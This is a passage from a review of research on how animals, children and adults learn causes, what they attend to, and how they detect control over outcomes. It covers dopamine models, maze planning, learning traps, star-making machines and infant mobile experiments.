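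This seems to favour looking forward. Suppose cue A came before all of the first 100 rewards, and the experimenters then add another 100 without A. A now comes before only half of the rewards, whether or not the extra ones have another cue, so the backward measure should fall by about the same amount in both cases. An animal that looks forward treats the two cases differently, because rewards without a cue lead it to expect reward all the time, and A then changes its expectation less.

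*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends ANCCR by arguing that animals may generalise between cues that precede the same reward. If an animal treats A and the new cue B partly as the same cue, a cue still precedes every reward when B comes before the extra ones, but only half of the rewards when the extra ones have no cue. The backward measure then also predicts more damage from extra rewards without a cue.

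This reply keeps ANCCR compatible with the data, but the forward-looking account predicted the result without an extra assumption. Training animals to tell A and B apart beforehand would test the reply. If generalisation explains the difference, the training should reduce it.

Experiments with neutral sounds raise problems for the simplest versions of both accounts. The review *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes recordings in which dopamine neurons responded to a sound that had never come directly before food. The sound had come before another sound, which was later followed by food. A neuron that signalled only the value an animal had directly experienced should not have responded. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors*, artificial bursts of dopamine helped rats learn that one event follows another but did not make the cue itself rewarding. The 2025 study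 of striatal dopamine similarly concludes that the signal reflects errors in predicting other things as well as reward.

Such a signal could help an animal build a broad predictive map, including relations that are useless at the time. ANCCR can explain learning between two neutral sounds only if the sounds themselves count as meaningful enough to start a search for causes, and that assumption makes its learning less selective.

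Despite the word "causal" in ANCCR's name, its formula only compares how often events occur together, so it cannot establish that a cue causes a reward. A cue can come before most rewards because a hidden timer produces both. To tell this case from a true cause, an animal would have to produce the cue itself and see whether the reward still follows.

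## Experiments with adults, children and infants

Adults usually keep what their task requires and lose much of the rest, which can make it harder for them to adapt when the task changes. Young children are less selective, and babies a few months old already try to affect things around them. Unlike rats, people can tell researchers what they noticed and what they think causes what. But most of these experiments examine what people learn, and few compare how well people with different representations adapt to a change.

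### Planning with part of a maze

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, suggest that people plan with a simplified version of the situation, which they call a construal. It contains only some of the situation's causes and effects. For someone crossing a living room, one cause and effect is that walking towards the couch means bumping into it. They define the value of a construal as

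(how well its plan works in the real situation) − (number of causes and effects it includes).

In an invented example, a person loses 1 point for each step across a room. The room has a couch and a coffee table, but only the couch is in the way. If the person's plan ignores the couch, they run into it and take 9 steps instead of 6.

| What the plan includes | Steps | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | −9 |
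| The couch | 6 | −7 |
| The coffee table | 9 | −10 |
| Both | 6 | −8 |

The best construal includes the couch and leaves out the coffee table. If bumping into the couch were less bad than taking one extra step, the best construal would leave out the couch too.

To test the idea, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles in new places. Afterwards, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and tended to report more awareness of those that the best construal would include. The same was true when the obstacles disappeared before the dot moved, so that people had to plan the whole route in advance.

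A further experiment tested whether people simply remember whatever they pass. It used mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still mattered for choosing it. After each maze, people saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. The construal model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence. The researchers also fitted a statistical model with the construal predictor and ten others, including visual cues and a successor representation. Removing the construal predictor worsened the fit more than removing any other.

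Memory is only indirect evidence of which obstacles people considered when planning. Ho and colleagues also don't explain how people find a good construal. Seven obstacles allow 128 possible subsets, and the formula scores each subset by how well a plan based on it would work in the real maze, which a person who ignores most of the maze can't easily know.

Leaving things out also did unusually little harm in this experiment, because the whole maze was visible during planning and a person who ignored an obstacle could look at it again if it became important. A narrow plan limits a learner less when the omitted details are still available than when the learner never took them in.

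### Remembering what the task asks about

Shin and Gerstenberg, in *Learning what matters* (2023), tested which details people fail to remember. Participants first learned which objects turned on a machine. The objects were dark or light cubes and cylinders. Only shape mattered for some participants, and only colour for others. After participants had made 16 predictions, the researchers unexpectedly asked them which object they had just seen.

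Suppose shape matters and the last object was a dark cube. Someone who remembered only the shape could confuse it with a light cube but not with a dark cylinder. People who answered wrongly tended to make this kind of mistake. The tendency was statistically significant when the researchers withheld the result of the last prediction, but fell just short of significance (p = 0.06) when they showed it.

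People who had made only two predictions showed no such tendency. They also remembered the object better than people who had made 16, so practice at the task had worsened recall. When both shape and colour mattered, people again remembered more and favoured neither feature.

In a second experiment, people predicted whether a block sliding down a ramp would cross a finish line. The colours of the block and ramp showed how much friction each had. In one version, a black block stopped at position 1 on a yellow ramp and position 2 on a blue one, while a red block stopped at 3 or 4. The finish line lay between 2 and 3, so the block's colour was enough to predict whether it would cross. The surprise question was where exactly each block would stop. When the correct answer was 2 or 3, people still put the block on the correct side of the line in an estimated 90% of their mistakes.

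That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A person who remembers the black block but forgets the effect of the ramp will answer 1 instead of 2, whereas answering 3 means getting both colours wrong. Mistakes on the correct side would therefore be more common even if people remembered both colours equally well. Better evidence comes from a third group, who watched essentially the same clips with the finish line between 3 and 4. They tended to mistake position 2 for 3, not for 1, because their task was different.

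People seem to have neglected the ramp's friction because it didn't affect the answer they had to give, even though it is also a cause of where the block stops and they had seen each clip four times. Shin and Gerstenberg conclude that people favour causally relevant information, but the information people kept is closer to a set of task-relevant variables than to a causal model of the scene.

### How attention narrows

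People need to consider many features before they can tell which ones to ignore. In *Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning*, participants predicted which of two stimuli would bring a reward. When a simple rule determined the answer, they narrowed their attention to the relevant feature only after they discovered the rule.

Looking at fewer features can speed up learning. *Bidirectional Influences of Information Sampling and Concept Learning* reports a simulation with one reliable feature, in which a learner that chose which features to look at learned faster than one that always looked at every feature.

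Real people narrow their attention less consistently. In *The Effect of Feedback on Attention Allocation in Category Learning*, participants spent less time looking at the least useful feature by the end of training, but they were not significantly less likely to look at it at all. In *Development of Attention and Accuracy in Learning a Categorization Task*, Coppens, Postema and colleagues (2021) tracked people's eyes as they learned to sort imaginary aliens. The participants' accuracy improved with practice, but the ratio of their attention to relevant versus irrelevant features did not. People can therefore base their decisions on the right features while still looking at the others.

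The kind of training also matters. In *The training–discovery paradox*, explicitly trained people looked at uninformative features 3.8 times on average, compared with 5.8 times for untrained people. Implicit training had no detectable effect on these looks. However, the explicitly trained group also looked less often at the useful features (9.6 times against 13.3). Uninformative features made up 28% of their looks, only slightly below the untrained group's 30%, so they had mostly learned to look less at both kinds of feature.

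### What it costs to stop looking

In 2010 Aaron Hoffman and Bob Rehder described a drawback of classification training that they called learned inattention. People who learn to sort things by one feature stop attending to others, which puts them at a disadvantage if one of those later becomes important. Researchers used the shift tests with rats and monkeys to look for a similar disadvantage.

A learner can correct such a mistake if it keeps receiving evidence. In 2018 Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis studied learning traps, in which a false belief leads people to avoid the experiences that would correct it. For example, someone might pick berries in a wood where small red, large red, small black and large black berries are equally common, and only the small red ones make her ill. If the first red berries she eats are small, she may decide that all red berries are bad. She then eats only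 the black ones, which are half of the berries she finds, although three-quarters are safe, and every healthy day seems to confirm her rule.

A trap also keeps a learner from noticing later changes. If the small red berries become harmless the next year, she won't find out, and more practice with black berries won't help. She needs to taste a red berry occasionally or see somebody else eat one.

### When children notice more than adults

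If adults miss things because they are good at selecting relevant information, people who are worse at it should sometimes do better. In 2017 Daniel Plebanek and Vladimir Sloutsky found that children can notice things that adults miss. According to *Children exhibit superior memory for attended but outdated information compared to adults*, researchers have often observed that adults do better with task-relevant information and children do better with irrelevant information.

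Children don't notice more than adults in every task. *I can see clearly now* tested whether people noticed an unexpected stimulus while doing a task. During an easy task, 15 of 16 adults noticed it, compared with 6 of 20 children aged 7 or 8. During a harder task, 12 of 16 adults and 1 of 20 children of that age did. *Sustained Inattentional Blindness Does Not Always Decrease With Age* found no significant difference between children aged 7 to 14 and adults in how often they noticed an unexpected moving object.

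One possible explanation is that children spread their attention over all the features of what they are looking at, but have little left for anything new when a task is demanding. If so, a child might adapt faster than an adult when a familiar feature that used to be useless becomes important, and slower when the important thing is new. None of these three studies tested this.

### New rewards and new connections

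Another kind of experiment compares how people respond to a changed reward and to a changed environment. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a design with two sequences of three stimuli. In this version, the rewards are invented:

- A₁, A₂, A₃, then 10 points
- B₁, B₂, B₃, then 1 point

People then see part of each sequence again, starting from A₂ and B₂. In one condition, the rewards swap, so A₃ brings 1 point and B₃ brings 10. In the other, the third stimuli swap, so A₂ leads to B₃ and B₂ leads to A₃, while A₃ and B₃ keep their old rewards. Finally, people choose between A₁ and B₁, which they have not seen since the change. In both conditions, B₁ is now the better choice.

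The successor representation, the predictive map from the previous section, handles only the first of these changes. After the second change, its entry for A₁ is out of date because the person has not gone through A₁ again. A learner that stores single steps can handle both changes.

| What the learner stores | After the rewards swap | After the third stimuli swap |
|---|---|---|
| The value of each starting point | Still chooses A₁ | Still chooses A₁ |
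| A predictive map | Chooses B₁ | Still chooses A₁ |
| Single steps | Chooses B₁ | Chooses B₁ |

In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better to changed rewards (a task shift) than to changed transitions (a mechanism shift). *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites this result as evidence that people have the difficulty with changed transitions that a predictive map would produce.

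However, people could store single steps and still show this pattern if they learned new rewards faster than new transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a learner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. With the invented rewards and no discounting, when the rewards swap, one new example of each sequence lowers the learner's value for A₁ to 1.9 and raises its value for B₁ to 9.1, so it now prefers B₁. When the third stimuli swap, the values after one example of each sequence are 7.3 and 3.7, so the learner still prefers A₁. After two examples of each, the values are 5.4 and 5.6, and it switches to B₁.

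More practice could therefore help distinguish the two explanations. Someone who learns connections slowly should switch after seeing the new endings often enough. Someone with a simple predictive map should not switch, however often they start from A₂ and B₂, unless they also mentally rehearse the whole sequence.

### Machines that make stars

So far, people have only had to observe and choose. Yiu and colleagues studied what 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults learn about the effects of their actions. Participants watched a narrator drop stars into three machines, each with a small, a medium and a large slot. Every star came out as a new star.

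- One machine always made the same size of star, whichever slot the narrator used. It was large for some participants and medium for others.
- One made a star that matched the size of the slot.
- One made stars of random sizes.

The first machine is controllable but not variable, the second is both, and the third is variable but not controllable. Participants saw three results from each slot, and all 27 stars stayed on the screen so that nobody had to remember them.

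Each machine then gained an extra-small slot, and participants had to make a star smaller than any they had seen. Next, they had to make hats in three sizes. Finally, they had to make bright and dim light bulbs, which meant applying the relation between slot and size to brightness. Chance levels depend on how many of the 12 slots would give the right result.

| Task | Children correct | Adults correct | Chance |
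|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-small star | 46% | 81% | 33% |
| Hats in three sizes | 56% | 87% | 22% on average |
| Bright bulb, if the constant machine made large stars | 72% | 77% | 42% |
| Bright bulb, if the constant machine made medium stars | 58% | 70% | 8% |
| Dim bulb | 48% | 69% | 17% |

Both groups did better than chance on every task. The random machine could produce any size the hat task required, but not reliably. Children chose it for only 23% of the hats and adults for 8%.

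The bulbs test what participants assume more than what they know, because nothing they had seen showed how the machines affected brightness. The correct answer was to treat large as bright and small as dim, which most people found natural. In a real environment, a machine that controls size might make every bulb equally bright, and that assumption would be wrong.

Study 2 tested whether 66 children and 60 adults could ignore variation that they didn't control. It used two machines with three slots each. In one machine, the slot determined a star's size and its brightness was random, while in the other the reverse was true. Participants now dropped the stars into the slots themselves, three per slot, for a total of 18.

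| Task | Children correct | Adults correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-large star | 45.5% | 63% | 12.5% |
| Extra-bright star | 42% | 70% | 12.5% |
| Large hat | 59% | 72% | 17% |
| Small hat | 53% | 65% | 17% |
| Bright bulb | 55% | 77% | 17% |
| Dark bulb | 55% | 58% | 17% |

When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that controlled size. When asked about making things brighter, 71% of children and 88% of adults chose the one that controlled brightness. Children as young as five can therefore often tell which quality their actions control, even when another quality varies just as much.

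Children's success rates with new stars were almost the same in Studies 1 and 2. The results look more impressive in Study 2 mainly because Yiu and colleagues calculated chance using all eight slots, whereas in Study 1 they counted only the three extra-small slots as possible choices.

### Does seeking control teach people about causes?

Yiu and colleagues claim that better causal models bring more control and that seeking control improves causal models. The first claim is plausible for causes that people can act on. For example, someone who has learned what the slots do can make a small star on purpose.

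The experiments provide much less evidence that seeking control leads to a better model. In Study 1, participants learned by watching the narrator, and in Study 2, everyone had to try every slot equally often. No group had to learn without seeking control, so the experiments can't show that seeking it improved anyone's model. The tasks also gave people targets, most of which only a controllable, variable machine could reliably meet. Anyone who wanted to follow the instructions would choose that machine, whether or not they valued control for its own sake.

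Study 1 also tested that motive with a question that had no target, which is a better test. Participants chose one machine to keep. When the purpose was to "work to make new things", 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the machine that was both controllable and variable. When the purpose was to have more things to play with, 31% of children and 59% of adults chose it, and children chose each of the three machines about equally often.

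Empowerment, as defined earlier, predicts a stronger preference than this. With three slots, the machine that matched star to slot offers log₂3 = 1.58 bits. The constant and random machines both offer 0 bits, because the choice of slot doesn't affect the star. An agent that sought only empowerment would choose the matching machine for both work and play. Adults came fairly close to this, while children at play showed no clear preference for control. The children may have found the random machine more fun, or some of them may have chosen carelessly.

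The random machine also shows that a learner can cause an effect without being able to control it. Putting a star into the machine changes the star's size, so an accurate causal model would include that effect. But a learner who seeks only controllable variety has little reason to study the machine, and even less reason to study a cause they can't influence at all, such as the timer in the rat's box.

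There is better evidence that actions help children learn about causes in the first place. In 2012 Andrew Meltzoff and colleagues showed 24-month-olds a hand pushing a toy car against a block, which made a light come on. The children then pushed the car against the correct block. When the car had moved on its own with the same effect, the children did not push it, although they looked towards the light as if they expected it to come on. Like the crows in the previous section, they could predict an event without trying to produce it. Four-year-olds can work out what to do from such correlations alone.

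This suggests that children learn first from what people do and only later from events that nobody causes. It doesn't show that seeking control produces the later ability, since children also gain memory, language and experience between the ages of two and four.

### Infants who move a mobile

The best support for the idea that people value control in itself comes from studies of babies. In the 1970s Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from an infant's foot to a mobile above the crib, so that kicking moved it. Infants as young as three months learned to kick more. In studies of this kind, infants kept acting when they no longer watched the result, except for a brief glance to check that it was still happening, which suggests that they weren't acting just because they liked the movement. In 1972 John Watson found that infants smiled and cooed when their actions consistently had an effect,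 but not when the same effect occurred regardless of what they did.

Yiu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which infants alternated between kicking and lying still and watched what happened in each case. An infant who wanted only to see the mobile move would keep kicking, but lying still shows whether the kicks cause the movement.

Xu and Triesch (2026), in *Infants and Mobiles*, built a simulated infant that has to discover which of its four limbs moves a mobile. For each limb, it compares the distribution of the mobile's movement when that limb is in a particular state (moving or still) with the overall distribution. The more the two differ, the more influence the limb seems to have, and the more often the simulated infant moves it.

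Xu and Triesch compared this model with a simpler learner that repeats any action followed by a lot of movement from the mobile. Both learned the ordinary task. Then the researchers reversed the connection, so that the mobile moved by itself and stopped when the connected limb moved. The simpler learner used that limb less and the other three more. The causal model still identified the connected limb, because stopping the mobile is also an effect of moving that limb.

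### When an action makes the outcome less predictable

In a second comparison, Xu and Triesch tested a subtler rule that measures control by how much knowing an action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. They used a limb that moved the mobile unpredictably. When the limb was still, the mobile hardly moved. When the limb moved, the mobile's response fell into one of two widely separated clusters with equal probability. The causal model detected the connection, but the uncertainty-based rule did not.

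A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a mobile hangs still unless the infant kicks, and a kick swings it left or right with equal chance. The infant kicks in one of every 20 periods. The overall uncertainty about the mobile is then 0.34 bits. After a kick it is 1 bit, and without a kick it is 0. Xu and Triesch's rule averages the two reductions with equal weight:

½ × [(0.34 − 1) + (0.34 − 0)] = −0.16 bits.

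The result is negative, so the rule gives no sign that kicking matters, although the mobile never moves without a kick.

This is a good reason not to equate causing something with making it predictable. It doesn't count as strongly against empowerment, which depends on mutual information. Mutual information weights each action by how often it occurs, which gives

0.34 − (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0) = 0.29 bits.

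Kicking and resting lead to different outcomes, so a learner that measured mutual information accurately would detect the connection between its actions and the mobile's movement. The learner could choose whether the mobile swings but not in which direction.

When an experimenter disconnects the mobile, infants often kick harder for a while before they stop. A learner that only repeats rewarded actions should kick less from the start. Xu and Triesch add a term for surprise, which makes the simulated infant move a limb more when the result is one it had considered improbable. With this term, the simulation also reproduces the temporary increase in kicking. Such a burst could help a learner in a changing world test whether the old connection has really gone.

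In an earlier experiment with infants aged three to four and a half months, only those whose brain activity responded to the unexpected result had a clear burst of movement. This is consistent with the explanation. However, Xu and Triesch chose the strength of the surprise term to match recorded kicking rates, so the model's close fit to those rates is not an independent test. They present the model as a proof of concept. Nobody has yet tested real infants in the cases where the theories' predictions differ, which are a mobile that stops when they kick and one that responds unpredictably.

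### Finding out whether an action matters

Older children and adults can plan such tests. In *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability*, Raab, Foord and colleagues (2022) studied 90 people aged 8 to 25. Participants chose coloured planes that flew between three islands. With one pilot, the plane's colour determined the destination. Another pilot followed a fixed route whatever the colour. The pilots switched 11 times without warning, and participants had to work out which one was flying.

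The design separates control from predictability better than the star machines do, because both pilots were equally reliable. At first, each followed his rule on 90% of flights and flew to each of the other two islands on 5%, so a person could not detect a lack of control just by noticing that the results were random.

Only some choices help identify the pilot. Suppose the plane is at the lighthouse, and the fixed route goes next to the palm tree. Under the colour rule, a pink plane also goes to the palm tree, so choosing pink reveals nothing, while a green plane goes to the volcano. If someone who thinks both pilots are equally likely chooses green and lands at the volcano, the probability that colour matters rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05) = 95%.

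Children could tell the two situations apart, but accuracy rose with age. Adults learned to choose the informative plane more often as the task went on, while younger participants improved less. Among the half of participants who made more informative choices, accuracy clearly rose with age, but in the other half the age difference was not significant.

Raab and colleagues argue that random exploration may suit children. In their simulations, informative choices helped only a learner that already knew both pilots' rules and used them to infer which one was flying. Learners that estimated the pattern from experience did better with random choices, which gave them a wider range of examples.

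The age difference may have causes other than growing skill at detecting control. Everyone had learned the rules from instructions, and more adults than children could state all of them correctly afterwards. Working memory accounted for part of the improvement with age, but the study compared different people at one time instead of following the same people as they grew up, and Raab and colleagues advise caution about this result. Children might do relatively better if everyone had to discover the rules from experience.

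Participants of all ages tended to believe they had control, and they needed stronger evidence to accept that they didn't. This bias can protect against a learning trap. A person who wrongly believes that nothing she does matters may stop trying and never learn otherwise, whereas one who wrongly believes that her actions matter will keep acting and can discover her mistake.

### Knowing a cause without using it

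A learner can also understand a cause without using that knowledge. In *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning* (Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues, 2020), 90 people aged 7 to 25 dug for gold in two mines. One mine gave gold 80% of the time and the other 20%; otherwise they gave worthless rocks. In each territory, a hidden character interfered with 30% of the trials. A robber replaced gold with rocks, a millionaire put gold in both mines, and a sheriff left gold or rocks at random. After each result, participants judged whether the character had caused it.

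These judgements matter for learning. In the robber's territory, the better mine gives rocks with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the probability that the robber is responsible for any given rocks is 0.3 / 0.44 = 68%. A good learner should therefore mostly disregard rocks from that mine, but give full weight to gold, because the robber never leaves any.

Participants of all ages blamed the robber mainly for rocks and credited the millionaire mainly with gold, but their choices between mines differed by age. Models that discount results caused by the hidden character best fitted the choices of adolescents and adults. For children aged 7 to 12, a model that learned equally from every result, whatever its cause, fitted best. The children could describe the causal structure but didn't seem to use it when learning which mine was better.

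This resembles the result with the neural networks, which could reproduce a codebook but not use it for messages they had not been trained on. But Cohen and colleagues give other possible explanations. The children may have been less sure of their judgements and sensibly given them less weight, or they may have used causal knowledge in a way that none of the models captured. They also could not see the hidden characters, and might do better if they could see the robber at work.

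The task also gave them little reason to make the correction. The robber treated both mines alike, so the better mine still gave gold on 56% of trials and the worse one on 11%, and a child who ignored the robber could still choose correctly. Accounting for the robber would matter more if the robber left and a new mine opened that gave gold 70% of the time. Someone who had discounted the robber's rocks would value the old mine at 80% and stay there, while someone who had counted every rock would value it at 56% and move to the new mine, which is worse.
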